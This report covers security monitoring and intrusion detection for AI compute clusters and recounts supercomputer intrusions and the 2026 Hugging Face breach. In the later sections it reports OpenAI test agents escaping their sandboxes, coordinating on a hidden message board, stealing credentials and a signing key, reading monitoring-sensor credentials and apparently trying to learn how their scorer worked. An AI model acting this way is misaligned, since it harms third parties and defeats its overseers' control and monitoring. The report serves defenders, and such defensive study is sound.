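# Security operations and intrusion detection for AI compute clusters

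## What an AI compute cluster is and what its defenders watch for

An AI compute cluster is a group of servers that work together as one machine to train or run AI models. Each server, or node, usually holds several accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Some clusters have a few dozen nodes, while the largest have around 100,000 GPUs or more, spread over several neighbouring buildings. A training run produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them can run the model on their own hardware.

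Security operations is the continuous work of watching a cluster for intruders, finding out what they have done and removing them. Intrusion detection is the part of that work that notices them. AI clusters take much of their design from supercomputers, which are used for high-performance computing (HPC), and they inherit an old tension between security and performance. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) observed in *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that HPC users may value security only as long as it does not slow their research. They also observed that most operators put their resources into performance before security tools.

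### Four zones and one training job

The guide divides a supercomputer into four zones. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) applied the same division to AI data centers in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft published in July. The computing zone contains the nodes and their accelerators. The data storage zone holds training data, finished models and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training so that the work can resume after a failure. The access zone connects the system to the outside world through login nodes for users, data transfer nodes that move large volumes in and out and, in an AI data center, a gateway that receives requests for a model's answers. Administrators use the management zone to run everything else, including user accounts, logs, security monitoring and the job scheduler, which is software such as Slurm or Kubernetes that assigns work to nodes.

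Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by an infrastructure software company, describes a cluster of 63 nodes with eight GPUs each, on which five organisations trained a 102-billion-parameter language model in late 2025. On a cluster like this, an engineer typically enters through the access zone and submits a job to the scheduler in the management zone. Lablup's scheduler keeps the training job in the queue until it can assign all 60 required nodes together, because the training software locks up if some participants are missing.

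The nodes then loaded the last checkpoint and the training data from storage, reading at a combined rate of up to 230 gigabytes per second for about 25 minutes. After that, the storage network carried almost no traffic, the GPUs ran at more than 99% utilisation, and the heavy traffic moved to a second network, over which the nodes exchanged gradients (the corrections to the weights calculated from each batch of training data). During the main phase of training, the GPUs paused briefly about every 2 hours and 13 minutes while the nodes wrote a new checkpoint to storage. A third, physically separate network carried management traffic, and monitoring software on every node supplied readings every 30 seconds.

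Lablup's team collected these readings to find faults, but their regular pattern would also help a defender. A large read of checkpoint files during a quiet stretch would stand out, unless someone was restarting the job. After training, the model may leave the cluster through a data transfer node. Guo and Tomlinson call monitoring and logging essential there.

### What makes a cluster hard to watch

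The first difficulty for defenders is the network's speed. Each node in the Lablup cluster has 3.2 terabits per second of network capacity to the other nodes. Networks like this rely on remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one node read or write another's memory without passing through the operating system. Most security software works in or through the operating system. Guo and colleagues warn that traffic loses the protections of the kernel, the operating system's core, when it bypasses the kernel, and that the novelty and complexity of these technologies make suspicious activity harder to spot.

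Hardware also fails often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, or about nine a day if each server holds eight GPUs. For 100,000 GPUs, the paper estimates one failure every 18 minutes, while Lablup quotes another estimate of roughly one every 30. Nodes therefore reboot or go silent every day, and a rule that raised an alarm each time would overwhelm the people who read the alarms. The cause is often unclear even when no intruder is involved. Of the 21 node failures that Lablup's team examined, 11 lacked the error code that would have located the fault automatically, and the team listed four as having no known cause. When sixty nodes run the same program, however, defenders can fairly easily pick out one that behaves differently from the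 rest, and Lablup used this comparison to study failing GPUs.

Training runs save checkpoints often because failures are so frequent. Meta's method for training on 100,000 GPUs saves the model every 100 steps, or roughly every half hour at about 20 seconds a step. After a failure, the recovering GPUs fetch the current state of the model from healthy ones over HTTP. Copies of the weights therefore routinely accumulate in storage and cross the internal network. Their movement is not suspicious in itself, so defenders have to check which account moved them and where they went.

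Often the account belongs to software rather than a person. Schedulers and storage software act on users' behalf with high privileges, and Guo and colleagues point out that, in some configurations, an administrator on one compute node has the same powers on every machine in the system. Automated recovery also launches jobs. Lablup's software tried 73 times to restart failed jobs, typically 11 minutes apart, so a burst of job launches at 4 a.m. may mean only that a GPU has failed.

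### From telemetry to response

The people and systems that sort through all this form a security operations center (SOC). *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes the SOC as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. Guo and Tomlinson place its functions mainly in the management zone, with monitoring spread across the whole installation.

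Suppose a service account exists only to delete old files, and one night it reads every file in a recent checkpoint. The storage system logs the reads. Such logs, together with hardware counters and records of network connections, make up the cluster's telemetry. A SIEM (security information and event management system) collects the logs and checks them against detection rules. One rule might cover any account that reads a whole checkpoint and isn't on a short list of exceptions. A match produces an alert. Instead of a fixed rule, the SIEM might use a statistical model trained on each account's normal activity.

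An analyst or a program then triages the alert, judging whether it deserves attention and how urgently. The analyst might look for a matching job in the scheduler and call the engineer who owns the account. If the engineer changed the clean-up script that afternoon, the alert was a false positive. If nobody can explain the reads, the SOC declares an incident and responds by suspending the account, blocking outgoing transfers and preserving the logs.

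This report uses "incident" as defined in NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025). An event is anything observable that involves computing assets, such as a login, and an adverse event is one with a negative consequence. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate law or security policy. The word "imminently" is important for protecting model weights because it lets a SOC declare an incident and act on it well before anyone has shown that a copy left the facility.

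Detection can fail at any stage. MITRE describes the choice of telemetry as a trade-off, since too little leaves out the relevant record and too much overwhelms tools and analysts. It also considers data from the machines themselves generally more informative than data from network traffic, which is a problem for clusters whose owners resist running extra software on their nodes. An alert also does little good until someone reads it. In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used a language model to triage its security telemetry, and a correlation among several signals exposed the intrusion. Afterwards it changed its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week,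 which suggests that such signals had previously taken longer to reach one.

Detection differs from prevention, which uses measures such as passwords, access rules, separate networks and encryption to keep intruders out or files out of reach. NIST credits preventive work with stopping "some incidents" but treats a further one as inevitable. Access controls don't stop an engineer who has valid credentials, or a thief who has stolen them. Detection alone isn't enough either, because an alarm may come after the data have been taken. The two also help each other. Guo and colleagues recommend separate physical networks partly because traffic that stays on its own network is easier to monitor. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security data centers can cap the speed of transfers in and out. Such a cap slows a theft, which gives analysts more time to stop it.

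### The intruders and their traces

Criminals who want computing power, usually to mine cryptocurrency, are the most conspicuous attackers because they profit only while their programs are running and using processors and electricity. Guo and colleagues list abuse of computing resources as a threat to login nodes, and programs unrelated to the system's mission as a threat to compute nodes. A defender would expect the records to show busy processors with no matching job in the scheduler, or a job under the name of a user who never submitted it.

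Insiders leave much less evidence, because most of what they do is permitted. Their logins are genuine and their accounts are allowed to open the files. They may still stand out if they access an unusual amount of data, work at unusual hours, or open files from a project they don't work on. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) cited an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. Guo and Tomlinson add that insiders can expose models and data by accident, and an accident may look the same as a theft in the logs until somebody asks the insider what happened.

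State intelligence services are the most patient attackers and have the most ways in. A 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues graded attackers by "operational capacity", from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations, and listed 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company that co-wrote the report. A capable state may enter with stolen credentials and so resemble an insider. It may also tamper with firmware, the software beneath the operating system, which Guo and Tomlinson say can bypass many traditional controls and survive a full reinstallation. The operating system's own logs are then poor evidence, and defenders are more likely to find useful traces elsewhere, such as a login from an unfamiliar machine, a checkpoint read by an account that doesn't normally read them, or a long outgoing transfer.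 Thiergart estimated in May 2025, from informal contact with the companies, that most leading AI developers were still at least two levels below the highest of RAND's five security levels, which is meant for a developer that a state has made a priority target.

AI agents acting outside their task are the newest kind of threat. An agent is a model that carries out long series of actions by itself, and Guo and Tomlinson count agents as "insiders" because they work autonomously inside the system. The intruder at Hugging Face was an agent from outside. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had hacked the company's servers. A technical timeline from Hugging Face, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, or nearly three a minute. Investigators rebuilt them from the agent's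 own logs on a code sandbox (an isolated space for running programs) and matched them with Hugging Face's records. The records did not at first identify which model had driven the attack, as Hugging Face wrote on 16 July. According to Fortune, OpenAI revealed its models' role in a blog post on 21 July.

### Why weights are a special target

Model weights are a single set of files, whereas most of a company's secrets are scattered. A thief who gets all the files has the working model and needs none of the staff who built it. The concentration also helps defenders, who can in principle list every place the files are stored and every account allowed to read them. That list has to be complete, and Thiergart noted that in 2025 some developers still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops as well as in stored checkpoints. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) judges the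 know-how behind AI systems harder to protect than weights, because it is spread over source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some of it is simple enough to pass on in a short conversation.

Copying a model's weights also leaves the original in place, and the model keeps answering its users. SecurityWeek pointed out that a skilled intruder can take the weights without altering the original file, and the owner may never know. Any sign of the theft has to come from access and transfer records, so if nobody kept them, there may be no evidence of it.

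The owner also cannot recall or change a stolen copy of the weights. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, the company revoked and replaced the credentials that the intruder had reached, so the stolen ones stopped working, but weights cannot be revoked. Whoever holds them can run the model without the owner's filters or usage rules and, as Thiergart stressed, can remove the safety training that the developer added before release. The stolen model does lose some of its value as the owner trains better ones.

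## Intrusions into supercomputing centres

Publicly documented attacks on supercomputing centres go back more than twenty years. In the two most widespread campaigns, in 2003–2005 and 2020, the intruders mostly logged in with real users' credentials.

### Stakkato, 2003 to 2005

Researchers usually log in to a supercomputer through SSH, a program that opens an encrypted session on a remote machine. *Internet Attack Called Broad and Long Lasting by Investigators* (Markoff and Bergman, 2005) reported that an intruder who called himself Stakkato searched research computers for flaws that let him replace SSH with a corrupted copy that stole passwords. Many sites shared a single copy of SSH among tens or hundreds of users, so one replacement could steal all their passwords.

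Stanford's computing service described the usual sequence in an April 2004 alert, *Multiple UNIX compromises on campus*. The attacker cracked or intercepted a password, logged in as its owner and used flaws in the operating system to obtain root, the administrator account that can read and change everything on a machine. According to eWeek's *Supercomputing Hacks Tread Familiar Path*, he then added his own key to the machine's list of accepted SSH keys, so changing the stolen password did not shut him out. His targets included Stanford, the San Diego Supercomputer Center and parts of TeraGrid, a network of 11 American centres.

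A centre that had cleaned its own machines could be broken into again with passwords stolen elsewhere. In June 2004 the Swedish supercomputer centre NSC told its users, in a notice headed *Yet another intrusion*, that an intruder had stolen an account's brand-new password and used it to get in. Staff disconnected the whole centre from other networks and examined every machine. The disconnection also cut off the staff's own means of telling users what was happening. Staff asked users to check their own copies of SSH, because a corrupted copy elsewhere would capture each new password as its owner typed it.

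In later slides, NSC estimated that the campaign lasted 18 months, affected more than 1,000 sites and caused millions in damage. Investigators at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications traced the intruder by hand, following a chain of compromised machines through several American sites, then France and Croatia, to a 16-year-old in Sweden, according to a conference report from Fordham University. A court convicted him of six intrusions, suspended the sentence because of his age and ordered him to pay tens of thousands of euros. In 2009 US prosecutors also charged a 21-year-old Swede with stealing source code from the network equipment maker Cisco and breaking into NASA's supercomputing division, as Prince (2009) reported in *Swedish Hacker Indicted for Attacking Cisco, NASA*. It is less clear what, if anything, he took from the university centres.

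NSC's slides include a second case of the same kind, on a Norwegian cluster called Titan. The intruder had root on at least three machines, two of them login nodes, and had altered SSH there to save passwords in a file hidden among the keyboard layout files. NSC's first hint was a routine network ticket about the closure of part of a Norwegian facility "for security reasons".

### The European wave of May 2020

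On Monday 11 May 2020, the University of Edinburgh took ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer, offline because of what its status page called a "security exploitation". By Friday 15 May, the security company Duo's news site had reported that Hawk in Stuttgart, Taurus in Dresden, the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich and three systems at Jülich were also out of service. Thomas Schulthess, director of the Swiss national centre CSCS, said in a statement carried by The Cyber Post that the centre was investigating "illegal access".

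By then many users had replaced passwords with SSH keys. A user keeps a private key on one machine and places the matching public key on every machine they want to log in to. A passphrase can protect the private key, but SSH also accepts an empty one, which lets anyone who copies the file log in as its owner. In a statement of 21 May that Duo quoted, the Leibniz centre blamed the combination of private keys with empty passphrases on compromised external systems and a software error that let an ordinary user become an administrator.

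Together these let the intruders move from one centre to another. Researchers who need a lot of computing power often have accounts at several centres, and an intruder with root at one centre could read the private keys stored there and use them to enter the next. Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, pointed out that SSH also keeps a list of the machines each user has visited, so the intruder did not have to guess where a key might work. An administrator sees only the public key and cannot tell whether the private key has a passphrase or which machine it is on.

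The intruders' motive is still disputed. The security team of EGI, a European federation of research computing sites, published two case reports on 15 May. According to SecurityWeek's summary, the intruders used some machines to mine the cryptocurrency Monero and others to relay traffic. EGI left open whether the two incidents were related. Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) made a fairly good case that they were: both involved logins from the same compromised host at a university in Kraków, and a server in China linked to both had used the same security certificate as the mining server.

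Cryptocurrency mining would suggest ordinary criminals, and Cado leaned towards that explanation. But in Cado's account, the mining server belongs to the first incident, while the British attacks match the second, in which the intruders left one program that gave them root access and another that removed their traces from log files. The Cyber Post described mining as the aim of both incidents. The University of Edinburgh told The Block that reports of mining at ARCHER were "incorrect", as quoted in *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Davenport suspected that the mining was camouflage. On 20 May, EGI (2020) wrote only that mining software had affected some of the targets.

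ARCHER came back online on 21 May, after ten days, and from then on required both a key with a passphrase and a password. The Leibniz centre cancelled every user's password and keys. More than two weeks after the attacks began, Duo reported that Leibniz, Taurus and Hawk still had no date for reopening. RWTH Aachen escaped the attacks, but its *Statement on attacks on high-performance computing systems* (2020) advised anyone with an account at an affected centre to replace all credentials they had used or stored there, as well as those for any machine they had reached from there.

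### Eleven days at the University of Bath

Davenport, a mathematician at the University of Bath, directed the response as incident commander. His account is valuable because it records the timing of events and the mistakes. Bath's cluster, Balena, had about 3,000 processor cores and 400 users. The university had no plan for a security incident on it, and the cluster's manager was on paternity leave.

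Bath learned of the attack from an email about "issues with ARCHER", which the manager forwarded at 23:23 on 11 May. The subject line did not convey urgency. By the next afternoon the team had identified one affected account that could reach Balena. At 18:04 the system administrator saw no sign that anyone had obtained root but recommended blocking outgoing connections, and Davenport agreed within minutes. On Wednesday afternoon the administrator changed his mind, and Balena went offline at 15:27. That morning Davenport had discovered that the university's mail system was filing the team's messages about the incident as spam.

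Late that night another centre forwarded a description of two hidden files to look for. One gave root access and the other probably altered logs. The message included checksums, which identify exact copies of a file, but they were of limited use because the intruders had compiled the programs on the victims' machines, so the checksums could differ from site to site. Davenport told the team to ignore the checksums, since nobody has a legitimate reason to keep a file of that name with root privileges. Detection rules based on what a file can do will stay useful longer than rules based on its exact contents.

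The team then had to decide who should change their passwords. They took 3 May as the start of the attack, so the intruders had probably had at least eight days before the first warning. The team found no evidence that a program had been capturing passwords in that time, but could not rule it out. The university was about to hold its first online examinations, and Davenport decided against resetting the passwords of all 25,000 account holders. Only people who had used Balena in the affected period had to change theirs.

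Balena came back online on 22 May, nine days after it went offline. The administrator had spent much of that time trying to rebuild it on a newer version of its operating system, but had trouble with the file system. The company that had assembled the cluster no longer existed. The team reopened the cluster on an updated copy of the old version without knowing which flaw had given the intruders root access. Davenport wrote in June 2026 that people without access to classified information still do not know.

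Davenport criticises most strongly how warnings were passed on. Jülich told the German office of Cray, the company that had built ARCHER. That office told Cray's British office, which told Edinburgh. Some of the larger British centres shared what they knew only among themselves, and universities with no contact in that group fared much worse than Bath.

### Kobalos

A quieter intruder was already active in the same community. In early 2021, the security company ESET announced that it had found a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder return at will, on high-performance clusters. ESET named it Kobalos and worked with the security team at the particle physics laboratory CERN and with other affected organisations. The first traces date from late 2019, and the operators remained active throughout 2020, according to Security Affairs. Other victims included a large Asian internet provider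 and a North American company that sells endpoint security.

Kobalos is about 25 kilobytes in size. It lets its operator access the machine's files and run commands, which is enough for almost any purpose, so ESET's researchers could not infer a motive from it. They described the number of victims as "very limited", which for such a sophisticated program suggested carefully chosen targets. In ESET's technical paper, *A Wild Kobalos Appears*, Léveillé and Sanmillan (2021) could not explain why the victims included so many supercomputers, which are usually harder to get into than other academic servers.

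Kobalos is the more worrying of the two cases for defenders. Miners keep processors busy, and an intruder who breaks into a dozen centres in a week will probably alarm one of them, but a small backdoor that waits for instructions uses little processor time and is less likely to be noticed.

### The Tianjin claim

The largest alleged theft from a supercomputing centre is also the least certain. On 6 February 2026, an account called FlamingChina posted samples on Telegram from what it claimed was a collection of more than 10 petabytes of data. The data apparently came from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which serves more than 6,000 clients, including Chinese defence agencies. A limited preview cost thousands of dollars and the full set hundreds of thousands, as Yee (2026) reported for CNN in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*.

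The account of the intrusion comes from the seller. Marc Hofer, a security researcher, reached a person on Telegram who claimed to have got in through a compromised VPN domain (a VPN lets outside users into a private network) and then used a network of automated programs to extract the data over about six months. That is an average of roughly five gigabits per second. Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne, who had studied the samples, thought the thief had spread the transfers over many receiving servers, a method he did not consider especially clever. Defenders are less likely to notice many small flows than one large one.

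Several experts told CNN that the samples looked genuine. The samples included documents marked "secret" in Chinese and technical files on bombs and missiles, and Cary called them "exactly what I would expect to see" from such a centre. They support the claim that someone obtained files belonging to the centre's clients. They are weak evidence for the claimed volume, the six-month duration or the method of entry. A seller who wants a high price has a reason to exaggerate the volume, and nobody outside has checked the duration or the method. CNN could not verify the origin of the data or the seller's story. If the story is true, the centre failed to notice the theft for six months, and it became public through the seller's advertisement.

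### Fugaku, November 2026

The newest case has a much better timeline. RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that runs the supercomputer Fugaku, announced an intrusion on 16 November 2026. According to *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (2026), on the news site 日本時事新聞, the intruder came in through a public web page that displayed the machine's operating status, and between 10 and 13 November moved from there into the internal network that administrators use. The intruder took control of several servers, and RIKEN found malicious programs on some of them.

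The contractor that maintains the system noticed suspicious traffic on Thursday 12 November, two days after the earliest known access, according to Jiji Press in *User Info of Fugaku Supercomputer May Have Been Leaked* (2026). RIKEN confirmed the intrusion at 16:33 on Friday, isolated the entry point at 22:07 and shut Fugaku down at 04:30 on Saturday. It told partner centres on Sunday morning and users that afternoon, almost 48 hours after confirming the intrusion. At the same time, it stopped all jobs and cancelled every user's login key.

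Those 48 hours matter because the intruder took credentials for outside supercomputers and cloud services. RIKEN's second report counted 430 of them in users' home directories, according to 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026). Of these, 233 were private keys with no passphrase, the weakness that the Leibniz centre had named six years earlier. RIKEN could not cancel the credentials itself, because only the organisation that accepts a key can refuse it. The intruder had already tried some of them on other systems, but RIKEN has not named those systems or reported whether the attempts succeeded. Kyoto University switched on multi-factor login for its supercomputer the day the news broke, according to 凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026), which cites Nikkei Asia.

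The intruder also reached names and email addresses for up to 4,222 Fugaku users and up to 375 users of Rikyu, RIKEN's new AI cluster with 1,600 GPUs, because the two machines shared a user database. RIKEN has found no specific evidence that research results leaked, although research files were among those exposed. On 20 November it still had no restart date and said it would reopen only after separating public pages from the management network. Fugaku costs about 14 billion yen (88 million dollars) a year to run, and RIKEN acknowledged that security takes a small part of that compared with electricity and other running costs.

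### Shared trust and missing cases

Every well-documented case here involves trusted logins from one system to another. Stakkato and the intruders of 2020 got in through such logins. The Fugaku intruder got in through a web page, but the keys in the home directories would have allowed similar logins to other centres. A centre's exposure therefore depends on how its users protect their keys elsewhere, which its administrators cannot inspect.

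News of an intrusion also usually came from outside the centre. Bath learned from a mailing list, ARCHER from a hardware supplier and the public from a seller on Telegram. Fugaku's contractor noticed the traffic directly, and that case has the shortest known gap between entry and suspicion, at two days. The gap was at least eight days at Bath and perhaps six months at Tianjin.

Averaging those figures would not give a reliable typical dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and discovery, because they cover only intrusions that somebody found and made public. Most of the intruders had done something conspicuous: Stakkato kept coming back, the 2020 group hit many centres within days, and FlamingChina advertised. Someone who copied one directory in 2019, kept quiet and never returned would not appear in this record. The record also overrepresents public centres, because they have thousands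 of outside users who must be told to change their keys, whereas a company whose cluster serves only its own staff can often deal with an intrusion privately.

Even a published case may leave it unclear whether the intruders took anything. Edinburgh announced that it had found "no evidence" of any effect on research or personal data. Davenport was more careful in a message to his own university on 19 May 2020. He wrote that there was no evidence "either way" that the intruders had taken anything, and that they had brought a tool for cleaning the logs.

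## Intrusions into AI platforms and GPU clusters

AI platforms and company GPU clusters have a much shorter public record of intrusions than supercomputing centres. The best-documented intrusion was at Hugging Face in July 2026, because both Hugging Face and OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, published timelines. In the other large campaigns on record, the intruders mainly wanted computing power.

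### Hugging Face, 9 to 13 July 2026

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws, in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents escaped the sandboxes and inferred that Hugging Face might host material that would help them pass. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline published on 27 July, covers 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July.

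For the first two days the agents worked mostly outside Hugging Face. They took over a poorly protected application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, and first ran a command on one at 16:07. Hugging Face therefore had less than 58 hours, mostly over a weekend, to catch the intruders on its own production servers.

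The agents got in through a worker, a program that opens uploaded datasets so the site can preview them. One malicious dataset made a worker return its settings, including credentials for production systems, and another made it run the agents' commands. The agents then gained root access on the node running the worker, collected more credentials and used them to enter other clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an Italian IT company, puts the decisive step at 22:43 that Saturday, when the agents used a stolen credential with administrator rights over several internal clusters. The credential belonged to a shared connector that had those rights only because it was misconfigured.

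According to OpenAI, the agents went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours, and ran code on 41 workers. Late on Sunday they used a stolen key to connect an outside machine to Hugging Face's VPN. Two hours later they were copying private source code. Their last recorded action was on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut network access.

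Of the 17,613 actions that investigators recovered, 1,135 took place on Friday and 7,677 on Saturday. Saturday's actions averaged more than five a minute over the full 24 hours. A duty engineer who judged the threat by Friday's activity would have had little idea how much it would increase the next day.

Hugging Face could see what the agents did but not how many were involved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reviewed the agents' transcripts at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but the transcripts suggested that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic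 scorer worked. The motive matters because investigators tend to look first at the files they think an intruder wanted.

### Why the alarm came late

Several of Hugging Face's defences produced signals during the attack, including the SIEM and tools that watch running programs. According to noze, the alerts were not given a high enough severity, and nobody put them together in time. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes a description of how defenders had to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems while the agent kept trying new routes.

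*17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？* (knightmare, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese IT forum, imagines how such an attack might look to the engineer on duty. Four systems each record one event that could pass as minor: a package server contacting an unfamiliar address, a short-lived job reading a credential, activity on a rarely used token, and a new process. The post adds that Hugging Face's tools had linked some of the signals but the result did not reach the person on call. This account is second-hand, but it fits the company's later change to its paging.

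According to Hugging Face's first disclosure, automated triage exposed the intrusion. Both accounts can be right if the triage linked the signals late or gave them too low a priority. The disclosure does not include the time of the first alert, so it leaves unclear how much of the weekend passed between a useful signal and a human response.

The agents passed commands and results through public services, including datasets on Hugging Face's own site, which made the signals weaker. As noze points out, an alarm based on a domain's reputation will not go off for these services, because their reputations are excellent. A defender has to check whether a particular worker has any reason to contact a particular service.

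### Forensics on an open-weight model

The security team recovered the agents' logs while stopping the intrusion, but the logs were too long to read by hand. Hugging Face first gave them to leading commercial models hosted by their developers. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

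The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights so that others can run it. Hugging Face ran the model on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs within the company. The company estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days.

The agents had encoded much of what they took, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team later recovered by decoding the traffic. Revoking only the credentials found by the plain search would have left most of the stolen ones working. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

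### What Hugging Face rebuilt and what the agents read

Hugging Face closed the entry routes, rebuilt the compromised nodes and revoked the stolen credentials. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. Workers can no longer query the cloud service that issues credentials to their nodes, according to noze. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been "no malicious intent", The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

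According to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents read was five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. The agents also read operational records of search queries. They read an internal database but did not alter it, and network traffic records ruled out bulk copying from it.

OpenAI's list is longer because it includes Hugging Face's own property. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and a 731-megabyte private benchmark file. They also took credentials for cloud accounts, the VPN and the company's messaging system. They copied encrypted data and a repository's full history, which OpenAI calls "large-scale exfiltration". The two lists are compatible, but anyone who read only the statement about customer content would underestimate the loss.

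The agents could also have done more damage, because they had write access to source code. They opened a draft change to a private repository, but it was closed without reaching production. Hugging Face then checked its published packages and software images against their expected fingerprints and found them intact. This check was as important as the inventory of what had been copied, because other people run the platform's files on their own machines.

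### OpenAI's warnings from May to July

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Most involved Artifactory, a server from which the sandboxed agents could install software packages. It was one of the few systems they could reach, and many of them shared a login to it.

The trouble began when agents were given tasks they could not complete. On 8 May an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files from the internet, but it had no internet access. It tried to get out by attacking Artifactory and failed, but it wrote a file there. Four days later another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began to reply. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Around that time an internal team noticed the agents' messages and some of the unauthorized internet access.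 OpenAI mentions no countermeasure from that period.

On 26 June agents obtained administrator rights on Artifactory. The next day a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which one machine tests many others for services it can connect to. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

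The tool had worked, and the responders had found the right source. They may have thought the source explained the port sweep, since a test of hacking skill could be expected to produce one. But the agents were supposed to attack their assigned targets, which did not include OpenAI's internal network.

The agents kept using Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found that someone had created an unauthorised user account and installed programs that could run commands. They concluded that someone had administrator-level control, so they took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached the public internet through the rebuilt server.

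The repair had closed the flaw that gave agents administrator rights, but it had not dealt with their cooperation. According to OpenAI, responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet understand its significance. Agents set up a new board on 8 July and used it to share leaked Hugging Face credentials two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

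### The alert of 19 July

At 08:46 on 13 July, the day Hugging Face shut the agents out, agents at OpenAI stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its access tokens. The theft went unnoticed, and the key let them forge administrator credentials at will. Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found the key and the forging code where earlier agents had left them, and regained administrator access.

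This time a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory's cloud identities at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents gained root on an underlying server and control of a whole Kubernetes cluster. They also read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder with these credentials may be able to interfere with the telemetry defenders see, so a SOC in that position needs a second source to check it against.

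In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI then rebuilt the cluster, its database and its storage. It also stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack, and moved that model's checkpoints to restricted storage.

OpenAI has since extended software that checks agents' written reasoning and actions for misconduct. OpenAI estimates that this system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, though the estimate benefits from hindsight. A page alone would not have been enough, since responders had looked at the June alert and let the run continue. OpenAI's new rule addresses that failure more directly. It expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that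 a serious alert is false.

### One incident in two sets of records

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the intrusion as a customer, to ask whether its own data had been affected. It did not yet know that its models had played a role. OpenAI dates this contact to 17 July, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

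The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside storage account the agents had used. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account.

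Neither company could easily have made the match alone. Hugging Face had traces of an unknown attacker, and OpenAI had what looked like an internal problem with a test. The match was possible because both had kept exact records of the credentials involved, but it came a week after the attack had ended.

The two companies' timelines still differ in places. Hugging Face's timeline, according to noze, has the agents running commands as root in the application at Modal from 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the first code execution there to 08:30. Such differences don't change the overall account, but they are a reason for caution about arguments that depend on a few hours.

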